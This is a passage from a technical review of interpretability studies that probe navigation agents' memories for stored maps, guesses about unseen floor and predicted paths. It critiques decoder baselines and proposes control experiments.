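*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) directly tests how much the choice of decoder matters. It studies FloWM, a network that learns to predict camera images of a simulated room. Six coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent with a camera moves around. FloWM receives 70 images along with the agent's actions, then 70 more actions without images. At each of these later steps, a decoder must predict which floor cell each block occupies. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

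FloWM's memory is a grid of 33 by 33 cells centred on the agent, with 256 numbers in each cell. FloWM keeps five copies of the grid, one for stationary content and four for content moving one cell per step, one for each direction. It shifts the four moving copies at every step, so the content stored for a block should move with the block even while the camera points elsewhere.

McMillen and Yilmaz read the same memory with two decoders. The single-cell decoder scores each cell with a weighted sum of the numbers stored there, using the same 1,282 weights for every cell, and picks the cell with the highest score. It can find a block only if the memory stores the block in the right cell and in a simple form. The convolutional decoder takes the whole grid as input and has about 7 million weights for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

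| Decoder | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional | 96.5% | 88.6% |

"In view" means the block lies within the area the camera would show, although FloWM receives no images at this stage. The choice of decoder hardly matters for those blocks. Of the out-of-view blocks that the convolutional decoder finds, about a quarter depend on combining several cells or on a more complicated calculation within a cell. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the decoder computes part of the answer for these blocks.

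In some cases, the decoder might make only a small correction to a nearly correct prediction in the memory. FloWM's memory includes a learned step that can move content by one cell, so the memory could hold a block right next to its true position. The single-cell decoder would then be wrong, while the convolutional decoder could learn to correct the error.

The better scores for blocks in view seem to have a different cause. Without camera images, FloWM predicts the image and writes it back into the part of its memory that is in view. As blocks entered the view, the convolutional decoder's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%, even though FloWM had observed nothing new. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this rise to the write-back. If they are right, FloWM's computation made existing information more usable before any decoder read it. The claim about blind agents requires that they do something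 similar with floor plans.

The choice of decoder can also affect how good FloWM's memory looks next to another system's. McMillen and Yilmaz built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as ordinary numbers, using positions supplied by the simulator. It found 90.8% of the blocks that were out of view, which is 2 percentage points better than FloWM with the convolutional decoder and 25 points better than FloWM with the single-cell decoder.

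Large decoders can also memorise their training examples. McMillen and Yilmaz trained new decoders for the original FloWM when they let the blocks move diagonally or two cells per step. The decoders found 93% of the blocks in their training videos but only 6.2% in new ones. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this problem by testing in new houses.

The most interesting result for anticipation is that the convolutional decoder could find blocks that had appeared in only one image. More than 100 steps later, it still found 30% of those that were out of view, while the tracker found almost none because one position doesn't give a velocity. McMillen and Yilmaz also checked the answers that fell on one of the four cells a block could have reached by moving in a straight line. Of these, 89% had the right direction, compared with 25% by chance. FloWM therefore seems to infer the direction from a single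 image, but McMillen and Yilmaz haven't identified the clue it uses.

The experiment covers only one synthetic room and one trained version of FloWM. The decoders differ both in how much of the grid they see and in how complex their calculations can be, so the 22-point gap can't be attributed to either difference alone. McMillen and Yilmaz also had to rebuild the convolutional decoder from its description, and their version scored 90% overall, whereas FloWM's developers reported 96%.

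The study also tests something easier than guessing about unseen rooms, since FloWM had seen nearly all the blocks before they went out of view. When blocks were out of view, the convolutional decoder found only 2% of the few that had never appeared in an image. Walls in houses are more predictable than sliding blocks, so a decoder might do better with them. But the study shows that a large decoder can make a memory look much better than a simple one does, especially for things out of sight. The map decoder for the blind agents was also large, and Wijmans and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler one.

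### A test with the exact record

These methods could be combined in a new test, and its main part would be the literal-record control. For each trip, researchers would save everything the blind agent sensed and draw it as a map of the visited floor, marking the collisions, the goal and the order in which the agent passed each place. They would then train decoders of the same design to predict the true floor plan from this map, from the agent's memory, or from both.

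Each decoder would have one input for the map and one for the memory, and the researchers would fill an unused input with zeros, as Hewitt and colleagues do in their experiments on language models. Every decoder would then have the same number of weights, so none would have an advantage in capacity. The score would count only cells the agent never visited, grouped by distance from the path.

Let $B$ be the map of the record, $M$ the memory, and $S_{\mathcal{V}}$ the best score that a decoder of type $\mathcal{V}$ achieves on the unvisited cells. The quantity to compare is

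$$\Delta = S_{\mathcal{V}}(M) - S_{\mathcal{V}}(B)$$

For a simple decoder and cells well away from the path, the possible results would mean the following:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Delta$ is positive | The agent's network had already done some of the inference, because the memory is more useful than the exact record |
| $\Delta$ is zero | The record alone could explain the decoded maps, so they are no evidence of stored guesses |
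| $\Delta$ is negative | The memory has lost useful parts of the record, but it could still contain some guesses |

A negative result is quite possible, since the memory seems to preserve detours poorly. Because this loss could hide real guesses, the researchers should also measure what the memory adds for a decoder that already has the record:

$$\Delta_{+} = S_{\mathcal{V}}(B, M) - S_{\mathcal{V}}(B, 0)$$

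As an invented example, suppose that for cells more than 1 m from the path, a simple decoder's balanced accuracy is 62% with the record, 60% with the memory and 67% with both. Then $\Delta$ is −2 points, but $\Delta_{+}$ is +5. The memory would have lost part of the path but would still contain information about unvisited floor that the decoder couldn't work out from the record.

Hewitt and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in ELMo. When they subtracted the baseline's score, the second layer seemed to add 0.16 bits about parts of speech to what the words alone provide. The figure rose to 0.20 bits when they gave the decoder both inputs.

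The researchers should repeat the comparison with decoders of increasing size. A perfect decoder could never do better with the memory than with the full record, so a real advantage for the memory should disappear as the decoders become more powerful. An advantage that appeared only with the largest decoders would probably come from a technical problem, such as too little training data for the decoder that reads the record.

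*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial precedent for this control. Bush and colleagues trained simple decoders to predict a Sokoban agent's future moves from its memory, and trained the same decoders on the raw picture of the puzzle to check whether they could work out the moves themselves. The decoders did far better with the memory. When they could also see neighbouring squares, their scores from the raw picture improved significantly, while their scores from the memory hardly changed. This suggests that the agent's network had already gathered the relevant information in the right square. But the agent could see the whole puzzle, so the result concerns its future moves, not unseen places.

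The control would also work for the second agent. Some second agents would receive the first agent's memory and others the exact record, and the same small network would turn either input into a starting memory. If the agents given the record saved just as much distance by crossing new floor, the shortcuts would not require stored guesses.

### Different houses and edited memories

Even a positive $\Delta$ would leave some doubt about what the memory contains. An agent might store a useful summary, such as "straight wall, 5 m long", which a simple decoder could turn into a prediction more easily than it could the map of the record. Such a summary would be a step towards guessing what is on the other side of the corridor, but the memory wouldn't yet contain the guess itself.

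To separate the two, researchers could take one trained agent and continue training copies of it in two sets of simulated houses. In one set, a long wall would nearly always have another wall opposite it, 1.5 m away. In the other, long walls would border wide rooms. The researchers would then move both agents along the same path beside a wall in a new building, so that both received identical readings.

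Both memories should hold much the same summary of the wall's length, but a guess about the opposite side should differ between them. The researchers would apply a decoder trained on the original agent to both memories, without changing it for either new agent. If it drew a second wall more often for the agent from the houses with corridors, the difference would have to come from the agents, because the readings and the decoder were the same.

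The main risk is that further training could change how the agents store information, causing the old decoder to misread their memories. McMillen and Yilmaz had a similar problem when they used a decoder on memories unlike those it had trained on. The researchers should therefore check that the decoder recovers the visited path equally well from both agents. A general loss of accuracy would also be unlikely to make second walls appear in the decoder's output only for the agent that had learned to expect them.

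Decoders can't show whether an agent uses the information they extract from its memory. Belinkov describes this as a main limitation of the method, and one remedy is to edit the memory and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A decoder based on weighted sums has a set of weights for each possible answer. Adding one answer's weights to the numbers in the memory makes the decoder more likely to give that answer, and may also make the agent act as if that answer were true.

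Bush and colleagues used this method on puzzles with a short and a long route. They edited the Sokoban agent's memory to mark the short route as one the agent wouldn't take and to point the agent towards the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

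A test on the blind agents would start with a memory from which a simple decoder reads the middle of a room as free, although the first agent never went there. Researchers would edit the memory until the decoder read that area as blocked, then give it to a second agent that would otherwise cut across the room. If the second agent now went round the edge, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, then the second agent would be responding to stored content about floor that the first agent never crossed. The edit must leave the recorded path and collisions unchanged, because moving a recorded wall could change the second agent's route even if that agent made all the inferences itself.

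## Do agents that can see hold such content?

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a map decoder on the memory of an agent with a depth camera. The decoder scored slightly lower on IoU with the trained agent's memory than with an untrained network's (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on balanced accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers found no convincing evidence either way. Most learned navigation agents have cameras, so it is unclear whether the findings about blind agents apply to them.

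### One memory, two scores

The two measures can disagree because a decoder can get a respectable IoU by giving the same answer everywhere. Suppose that 40 of the 100 cells in a map are free, and compare two decoders:

| Decoder | Free cells marked free | Blocked cells marked free | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every cell as free | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 40% | 50% |
| Uses some information about the house | 24 of 40 | 21 of 60 | 39% | 62.5% |

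The first decoder has no information about the house, yet its IoU is slightly higher. The real scores look much like this, so the untrained network's decoder probably marked most cells the same way. (If the researchers calculated IoU for blocked cells, marking nearly everything as blocked would have had the same effect.)

Balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure. It is 12 points above chance, which suggests that the trained agent's memory contains some information about the layout, but not much.

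Even a high score would have been weak evidence of anticipatory content. Unlike the blind agent's sensors, a depth camera shows much of the floor within 2.5 m of the path, and a decoder could reconstruct that floor from a record of the images. Anticipatory content in a sighted agent would have to concern unseen places, but Wijmans and colleagues didn't score those separately from places the agent had seen.

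A simulator would make this easy, since it can work out from the depth images which cells the agent has seen. Researchers could then score only the cells that never came into view. They could repeat the literal-record control with a much richer record by comparing the memory with a map of everything the camera had shown.

### Why the second-agent test doesn't work here

The experiment that transplants one agent's memory into another requires that the second agent be able to find a shorter path than the first. The best depth-camera agents already take nearly the shortest path, so a second agent could hardly do better, whatever the memory contained. Wijmans and colleagues therefore considered the test infeasible for these agents.

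A blind second agent might avoid this problem. It could gain a lot from the memory of a sighted agent that had just made the same trip. Comparing its performance with that of a blind agent starting with an empty memory would indicate how much usable layout the sighted agent had stored. The test still couldn't separate what the sighted agent had seen from what it had guessed.

### Does sight make a map unnecessary?

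Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents learn to build maps only if the task has no "trivial" solution. A blind agent that forgets where a wall is has to bump into it again, while a sighted agent can look. The sighted agent might need to remember only that the kitchen leads to the hall, since it can see the details when it gets there. The researchers point out that such a sparse graph of places and connections would be spatial but wouldn't yield a good floor plan.

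This conjecture is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The two agents also differed in their networks and training buildings, and the decoder may have been worse at reading the sighted agent's memory. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical agents with cameras of shorter and shorter range. If the conjecture is right, the maps should become easier to decode as the range shrinks.

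### Early work on which spots an agent can reach

An earlier study, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022), compared what agents remember about places in front of them and behind them. Each agent had a camera and a GRU memory and was tested in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Some agents had to find a named object, such as a bowl, and others had to reach given coordinates. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the better of the two object-finding agents succeeded in only 46% of episodes.

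The researchers moved every agent along the same routes, which a person had steered to include collisions and repeat visits. At each step they recorded the agent's memory and whether the agent could have stood at nearby spots in twelve directions and at three distances. They trained decoders made of many small decision trees to predict these labels from the memory in new rooms.

For the better object-finding agent, predictions for the nearest spot straight ahead had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and a ROC AUC of 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 means that the decoder gives a random reachable spot a higher score than a random unreachable one 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy fell steadily as the direction turned away from the front, was lowest behind the agent, and rose again on the other side.

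One would expect this pattern if the memory mostly reflected the current image, since the spot ahead is usually in view and the spot behind is not. The agent has often just come from the spot behind, though, so a good record of what it saw would have been enough to get that spot right. The memory did retain some history, because decoders using it predicted more accurately than those using untrained networks whether the agent had been at its current location before. The study did not separately test places the agent had never seen.

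A decoder can easily predict reachability without a map, as results from the agents that navigated to coordinates show. Decoders for these agents predicted it well in every direction, but so did decoders for untrained networks. When Dwivedi and colleagues blanked out the camera image, leaving only the distance and direction to the goal, the spots behind the agent became the easier ones to predict. Their explanation is that if the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place it moved from must be walkable. The decoder needs only information about the last step to infer this.

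The researchers tested whether the agents used the information by disabling the units that mattered most to the decoders, fixing each at its average value. In the object-finding agent, disabling reachability units made routes less efficient but slightly raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more. Disabling just ten units that tracked the target hurt efficiency far more. In the agent that navigated to coordinates, disabling as many as 50 reachability units had almost no effect. The information may also have been stored elsewhere, or the agent may not have needed to store it, since the camera provides it at every step.

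### A real robot's map of its surroundings

Janny and colleagues decoded maps from a much more capable agent. Their robot has a colour camera, four depth sensors that measure the distance to surrounding obstacles, and two estimates of its own position. Three times a second, its network chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. The network trained for 500 million steps in a simulator that imitated how the real robot accelerates and brakes. It reached 92.5% of its goals in the real building, compared with 10% for the same network trained without realistic motion.

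In addition to learning from reward, the network had to predict where the goal was relative to the robot, and the simulator supplied the correct answers during training. This training directly encourages the network to keep track of the robot's movements.

The full study covers 262 episodes with the physical robot. For the map experiment, Janny and colleagues trained a network to draw the 3 m by 3 m area around the robot from the agent's memory. They trained the network on scans of other buildings and tested it in their own, using memories from 20 simulated and 14 real episodes. They also overlaid the decoded maps from many moments and compared the result with the floor plan. They report that the two matched very well, even near doors and glass walls.

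The match is impressive for a decoder that had never been trained on real sensor data. But the combined map can look right even if each memory holds only the latest sensor readings. As the robot drives down a corridor, each such memory would yield a small map of the robot's current surroundings, and laying these maps end to end would reproduce the whole corridor. The researchers' software joins the maps, and it also has the robot's position at each moment.

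The individual maps are more revealing. They have large errors in the depth sensors' dead zone, the part of the square the sensors can't cover. This is the only region where memory would have to add to the current scan. The square extends 1.5 m to each side, which the robot covers in about two seconds at its usual top speed of 0.7 m/s. Much of the dead zone should therefore have been in view a few decisions earlier, and a memory that retained recent scans could have filled it in.

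Inference could also have filled in the dead zone. A gap right beside the robot, with sensed floor around it, is easier to guess than the next room. The decoder was trained on true maps that included the dead zone, so it could have learned to make that guess. It still made large errors there, which suggests the memory contained little the decoder could use.

Janny and colleagues leave out details needed to judge how strong this evidence is. They show the errors in pictures but report no accuracy figures, either overall or for the dead zone. They also didn't test a decoder on an untrained network's memory or on the latest scan alone. The second comparison matters most, because if the latest scan alone gave equally good maps, the experiment wouldn't show that the agent remembered the layout.

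### Turning into a dead end

The robot's behaviour is another hint that it doesn't anticipate much. Janny and colleagues describe a kind of "tunnel vision", in which the agent commits to a route that a person could rule out at a glance. In their example, the robot heads for a goal and turns into a dead end. The blockage is mostly visible from the starting point, and a person could infer from the visible part that the hidden part is closed too.

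That last step is the kind of inference at issue. An agent whose memory already marked the hidden stretch as probably blocked should have tried another way first. This one noticed the blockage when it got there, turned round and eventually reached its goal. On one route in the test building, where the walkable path was much longer than the straight-line distance, it failed every time.

A single example can't rule out such guesses. The agent might have judged the hidden stretch 60% likely to be blocked and still thought the shorter route worth trying. It might also have guessed correctly but failed to use the guess in planning. But a guess would save the most time when it concerns the floor beyond a visible obstacle, and the agent's wasted trips there give no sign of one.

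### Steering without readable geometry

Many recent navigators start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text, and learn to follow instructions such as "go down the stairs and turn right". Decoding results for these systems need particular care, because how well an agent navigates can be unrelated to how much geometry can be decoded from its internal states.

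In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) first trained an expert navigator that received no images, only exact measurements of the target's position, the robot's own speed and the locations of 50 clusters of obstacles. They then froze the expert and trained a second network to take a camera image and an instruction, such as "Navigate to the chair", and reproduce the 256 numbers in one of the expert's middle layers. The expert's remaining layers turned these numbers into wheel speeds. The combined system reached 90.4% of targets in its training room and 80.5% in a room not used in training.

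The researchers trained decoders based on weighted sums to recover the geometry from both sets of 256 numbers. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| What the decoder predicts | From the expert's numbers | From the camera network's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the target | 1.000 | near 0 |
| Distance to the target | 1.000 | near 0 |
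| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.989 | near 0 |

Yet when Subedi and colleagues passed both sets through the expert's final layers, the resulting steering directions matched in 84.3% of cases. The speeds of the individual wheels matched less closely, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60. The researchers conclude that the camera network preserves what the controller needs without reconstructing the geometry.

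The paper doesn't report how often the two would agree by chance, which could be fairly often if the robot mostly needs small corrections in a few directions. But the robot does find its targets, so the camera network's numbers must carry some information about where the target is that the simple decoders missed.

This experiment shows that a decoder can fail on a representation that supports good navigation, so the depth-camera agent's poor map scores are weak evidence that its representation lacks the layout. However, the experiment does not test retention or inference, because the system acts on one image at a time, carries nothing over to the next step, and assumes that the target is already in view.

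### A memory made of pictures

Other instruction-following agents have a memory made up of earlier camera images, unlike the blind agent's vector of numbers. The model processes these images again whenever it chooses an action. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies four such systems, each of which keeps a sample of the images from the trip so far. Their memory is therefore a selective record by design, and any prediction about unseen rooms has to come from the network that processes it.

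Makowski and colleagues tested how much the agents depend on this record by blurring the stored images, starting with the oldest. These are the success rates on a set of unfamiliar buildings:

| Agent | No images blurred | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

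Blurring the older half of the images lowered the agents' performance by 1.5 to 9 percentage points, and blurring nearly all of them lowered it by 20 to 43. The agents evidently use what they have seen, and the more recent views seem to matter most. Some of the drop may come from the blurring itself, because a long series of blurred images is an unusual input that could impair a model's performance even if it didn't need the information in them.

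The researchers also measured how much the blurring changed an agent's next move at fixed points along the correct route. This measure poorly predicted how much the blurring would hurt the agent's success. AwareVLN's moves changed less than NaVILA's, but its success rate fell further than any other agent's. CorrectNav's moves were quite sensitive to blurring, yet it coped best. Small changes can add up over a trip, and some agents recover from a wrong turn better than others.

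All of this concerns retention. It also shows why success in an unfamiliar building is weaker evidence of inference for these agents than for one that receives only coordinates. An instruction to go down the hall and up the stairs already specifies that there is a hall followed by stairs, so the agent has less to infer.

### Maps inside a language model

A language model can also navigate without images, from a text description of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a maze and asked it to move to the goal one square at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations just after it had read the map and trained decoders to predict from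 them what each square contained.

On 11 by 11 mazes, a decoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified up to 75.7% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within about two steps of their true positions, though it usually spread each over several neighbouring squares, and it was much less reliable about walls. A decoder without a hidden layer classified 39.1% of squares correctly on the same mazes. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form.

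The poor result of the simple decoder has a more mundane explanation. For each square, it received the model's internal numbers together with the square's coordinates $x$ and $y$, so its score for each possible content $c$ had the form

$$\text{score}_c = \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h} + u_c\,x + v_c\,y + b_c$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ stands for the internal numbers and everything else is a fixed weight. Moving one square to the right changes the score for "wall" by $u_{\text{wall}}$, whatever maze the model has just read. The decoder can't say that the third square is a wall in one maze and the fourth in another, except by shifting the same overall pattern. It would fail even if $\mathbf{h}$ contained a perfect list of walls in the plainest possible form. A separate set of weights for each square would be a fairer test.

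The larger decoder's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned in writing about its next move. The researchers suggest that the model's internal state had shifted from the layout towards the choice of action. The full map was still in the prompt, so the model did not need to keep the layout in that state.

The model's mistakes are more interesting. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best move on each decoded map as well as on the real one. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. This could mean that the model was acting sensibly on a faulty picture of the maze. But there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so quite a few mistakes would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Comparing the moves with decoded maps from other mazes would have provided a baseline for these chance matches.

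The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its internal numbers with those from a maze in which the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions from which the map had been decoded, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the numbers in every layer, either where the model reads the maze or immediately before it answers. The model may therefore not be using the map at the places where it was decoded.

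Because the model had been shown the entire maze, the study tests whether it retains what it has just read, not whether it makes guesses about unseen squares. Arghal and colleagues chose full visibility partly because the language-model agents they observed, including the leading ones at the time, performed poorly in partly hidden mazes and often retraced their steps. They wanted to study goals without the complication of incomplete knowledge, but a test of anticipatory content would need agents whose knowledge is incomplete.

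### Systems designed to predict what is out of view

Camera-based navigators can predict unseen space when their designers train them to. *Occupancy Anticipation* did this in 2020, and newer systems have extended the idea. *Fast Navigation Through Occluded Spaces via Language-Conditioned Map Prediction* (2025) uses a spoken or written instruction to predict an occupancy map beyond the camera's field of view, then picks an intermediate goal on that map for an ordinary path planner. The predicted map is an explicit output, so researchers can inspect it without using a decoder to recover it from the agent's memory.

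*Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (2026) comes closer to the belief states of probability theory. Its flying agent keeps a learned map of 50 by 50 cells and decides when to spend time on a new depth image. Between images, it must rely on the map's predictions. The map was trained on correct occupancy labels and examples from an expert pilot program, so it doesn't show whether a network will store such predictions without being trained to, which is the question raised by the blind agent.

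## Does the memory hold the agent's future, and does the agent act on it?

Besides guesses about unseen floor, a memory could contain predictions of the agent's own movements. These are easier to check, because researchers only have to let the agent continue and see where it goes.

### Predicting the blind agent's path

Wijmans and colleagues tried to predict the blind agent's future positions with the same kind of decoder they had used to recover its past ones. As before, the baseline was decoders trained on memories from unrelated trips.

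At 10 steps ahead, the decoder had a lower error than this baseline, both in metres and in relative error, which is the error in metres divided by the distance between the agent's present and future positions. Over longer intervals, its error in metres was no lower than the baseline's, and its relative error was higher.

The prediction at 10 steps could succeed without the agent having a plan. In that time, the agent can walk at most 2.5 m or turn 100°. It reads its heading and the goal's coordinates at every step, so its memory should contain both, and an agent walking north along a wall will probably be further north 10 steps later. A memory from an unrelated trip can't be used to make even this simple prediction, so a decoder given the current heading, the goal and the last action would have been a harder baseline to beat.

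The failure at long range looks odd, since a decoder with some information shouldn't do worse than one with none. Wijmans and colleagues explain that their decoder made large errors when the agent backtracked. Suppose, for example, that the agent ends up 4 m from its current position in eight cases out of ten, and turns back and ends up 0.5 m away in the other two. One decoder always predicts progress, and misses by 3 m in the first eight cases and by 4 m in the other two. The other has no information and always predicts no net movement.

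| Decoder | Average miss | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts progress | 3.2 m | 2.2 |
| Always predicts no movement | 3.3 m | 1.0 |

The two cases of backtracking ruin the first decoder's relative error, because they divide a large miss by a very short distance.

Wijmans and colleagues argue that a competent agent's backtracking ought to be unpredictable. A decoder could predict it from the agent's memory only if that memory contained the information that the way ahead is a dead end. But wasted distance reduces reward, so an agent with this information would go another way and wouldn't backtrack. The dead ends in the data are therefore the ones that the agent didn't foresee. It avoided any that it did foresee, so we can't use the decoder's errors to estimate how common those were.

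The argument works only if the agent is fairly sure about the dead end. Suppose a route would save 6 m if it is open and add 4 m if it is blocked, and the chance of a blockage is 30%. Trying the route saves $0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 4 = 3$ m on average, so a good agent should try it even if its memory contains the correct odds. The decoder must output a single position, so it would tend to predict the more likely outcome and be wrong whenever the route was blocked. The decoder's errors are therefore compatible with a memory that contains sensible but uncertain guesses about dead ends.

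The timing of the predictions would be more informative. Once the agent has bumped into the end of a dead end, its turn is easy to predict. If the decoder predicted the turn several steps earlier, the memory would already have contained some sign of the dead end. The researchers marked detours by hand but don't report how the predictions changed as the agent entered one.

### The next six seconds of a robot's path

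Janny and colleagues did a similar test on the agent that steers their camera-equipped robot. They recorded 500,000 simulated episodes and trained several networks to predict the robot's position and heading at each of the next 20 steps, or about six seconds, from its memory at a single moment. These are the errors for about 39,000 trajectories in buildings that the networks had not trained on:

| What the prediction uses | Position error | Angular error |
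|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of the memory's numbers | 0.767 m | 0.386 |
| The memory, rolled forward with the agent's own update rule | 0.564 m | 0.342 |
| Weighted sums, plus the goal and an action | 0.441 m | 0.205 |

The first method is a simple test of what the memory contains. An error of 0.77 m is fairly small for a robot that could drive more than 6 m in this time at its top simulated speed. However, the robot's sensors also measure its velocity, and one could predict a good deal by assuming that it will keep the same speed and direction. Janny and colleagues don't report how accurate such predictions would be. They would fail at corners, and the paper shows examples in which the predicted path turns where the robot did. But it shows only four trajectories, and an agent with a camera may simply have seen a wall ahead and an opening to one side.

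The second method tests whether the rule by which the agent updates its memory can also carry the memory into the future. Normally, the rule combines the old memory with new sensor readings. Future readings aren't available, so the researchers trained an extra network $\psi$ to provide a substitute. Leaving out the GRU's gates, each step is

$$h_{t+i} = \sigma\big(W h_{t+i-1} + \psi(h_{t+i-1})\big)$$

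where $h$ is the memory, $W$ contains the agent's own weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. This gave better predictions than the weighted sums, though the researchers call the results "lukewarm". The improvement could come largely from $\psi$, which has three layers of 1,024 units and learned to make exactly these predictions. Repeating the test with random weights in $W$ would show how much the agent's own rule contributes. The agent also has no $\psi$, so it can't run this procedure while it navigates.

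The third method had the smallest errors, but it is the least informative about the memory. Janny and colleagues describe its extra inputs as the goal and a single previous action. In their formula, though, the prediction for step $t+i$ uses the action $a_{t+i-1}$, which comes immediately before the predicted position. For the last of the 20 steps, the agent chose this action 19 steps after the researchers recorded the memory. If the code follows the formula, the network receives information about the future, for instance that the robot will be turning left at that point.

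Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory contains short- to medium-range plans. This is plausible, since momentum alone can't easily explain the predicted turns. But without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the accuracy depends on a plan.

### Foraging agents

The longest predictions come from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose foraging agents can see only a small area around them. For each interval $k$, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the agent's displacement $Y_{t+k}$, east–west and north–south, from the 512 numbers in its memory. Ridge regression chooses the weights $A$ and constants $b$ that minimise

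$$\sum_t \lVert Y_{t+k} - (A h_t + b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the result more stable when some units are inactive. The researchers fitted the decoders to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. Up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, the predictions beat a baseline calculated from the agents' average displacement, but only for agents that also learned to predict their own position during training.

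This baseline is also easy to beat. An agent at the eastern edge of the world can't go further east, so over the next 100 steps it will probably move west. These agents also return occasionally to their starting point in the centre. So a memory that held only the agent's current position would allow better predictions than the average displacement does. This is also true of predictions about the past, because an agent at the eastern edge must have come from further west.

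This would explain why predictions fell to chance in agents that hadn't learned to track their position. It also fits the finding that the decoders for past and future positions relied on many of the same units. But the overlap shrank at longer intervals, the opposite of what one would expect if current position explained everything. A decoder given only the current position would show how much is left for a plan to explain.

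The agents' choices provide some evidence that they predict what is in places out of view. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions to return to one patch of food instead of another, treating 50 steps before each meal as the time of the decision. The agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. Eating uses up the cows, so the agents may have expected the patches where they had eaten more often to be depleted, which would be a prediction about places they couldn't currently see. However, the effect was weak, and a habit of moving on from places where it has already eaten would serve an agent just as well.

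### When a predicted path implies a predicted place

An agent's path depends on both its habits and its surroundings, so regular habits can make the path predictable even if the agent's memory contains nothing about what lies ahead. If the agent usually walks towards goals and its goal is straight ahead, "3 m further on" is a good prediction of where it will be in almost any building. The prediction is right only if those 3 m are free, but the memory needn't contain that information.

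Suppose instead that the decoder predicts a left turn 2 m ahead, at an opening the agent hasn't reached or sensed. If it predicts such turns in buildings that have the opening, but not in otherwise similar buildings that don't, habit can't explain the predictions. Either the memory contains a prediction of the opening, or the decoder infers one from clues in the memory. Distinguishing these possibilities would also require the literal-record control.

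A predicted path is therefore evidence that the agent has a model of the place only where it crosses ground the agent hasn't sensed and departs from the path its heading, goal and habits would suggest. These departures also have to match the real layout more often than they would by chance. None of the three studies separates its predictions in this way.

Even a path that passed this test would reveal only a narrow strip of the building. The memory may hold a plan to turn left without holding anything about what is on the right. Unlike a floor plan, a plan for one trip might not help the agent reach other goals.

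### A forecast that doesn't steer the robot

Information can be in a memory without affecting what the agent does. The robot's agent provides a clear example, because Janny and colleagues trained it together with a "critic", a part of the network that uses the memory to estimate future reward.

In one episode the researchers describe, people blocked a doorway that the robot had been heading for. The critic's estimate fell as the robot looked for another way, and became negative when it tried to get past some glass panels. When the robot gave up on this route and turned back, the estimate rose sharply, well before the robot reached its goal through a different door. The memory evidently contained some information about how the trip was likely to go, but this is a single episode, analysed afterwards.

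The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge which actions were better than expected. After training, the agent chooses its actions without that estimate. The same information might still affect its actions in another way, but the critic's ability to extract it from the memory doesn't show that it does.

### Erasing the memory

To test directly whether the agent uses its memory, Janny and colleagues set the memory to zero at regular intervals on the real robot. Each time, they also made the robot's current position the new starting point and recalculated the goal's coordinates, because the old coordinates might have been useless to an agent that had just lost its memory.

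| When the researchers erased the memory | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3 |
| Only within 2 m of the goal (the standard setting) | 100% | 63.3 |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9 |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9 |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9 |

The agent failed more often when its memory was erased more often, so it does depend on its memory. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few trips. The three lowest success rates under periodic erasure correspond to 17, 16 and 15 successes out of 20. The standard setting also averaged 92.5%, not 100%, over four other runs of 20 trips, so erasing the memory every 3 seconds may lower the success rate by less than 25 percentage points.

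But the erasures also helped. When the researchers never erased the memory, the robot often stopped too early and reached only 40% of its goals. They attribute this to the goal coordinates, which stay fixed relative to a starting point that may be far away by the end of a trip. Resetting the coordinates along with the memory helps the robot through the last few metres. The periodic resets may have had a similar benefit. If so, forgetting did more harm than the results show.

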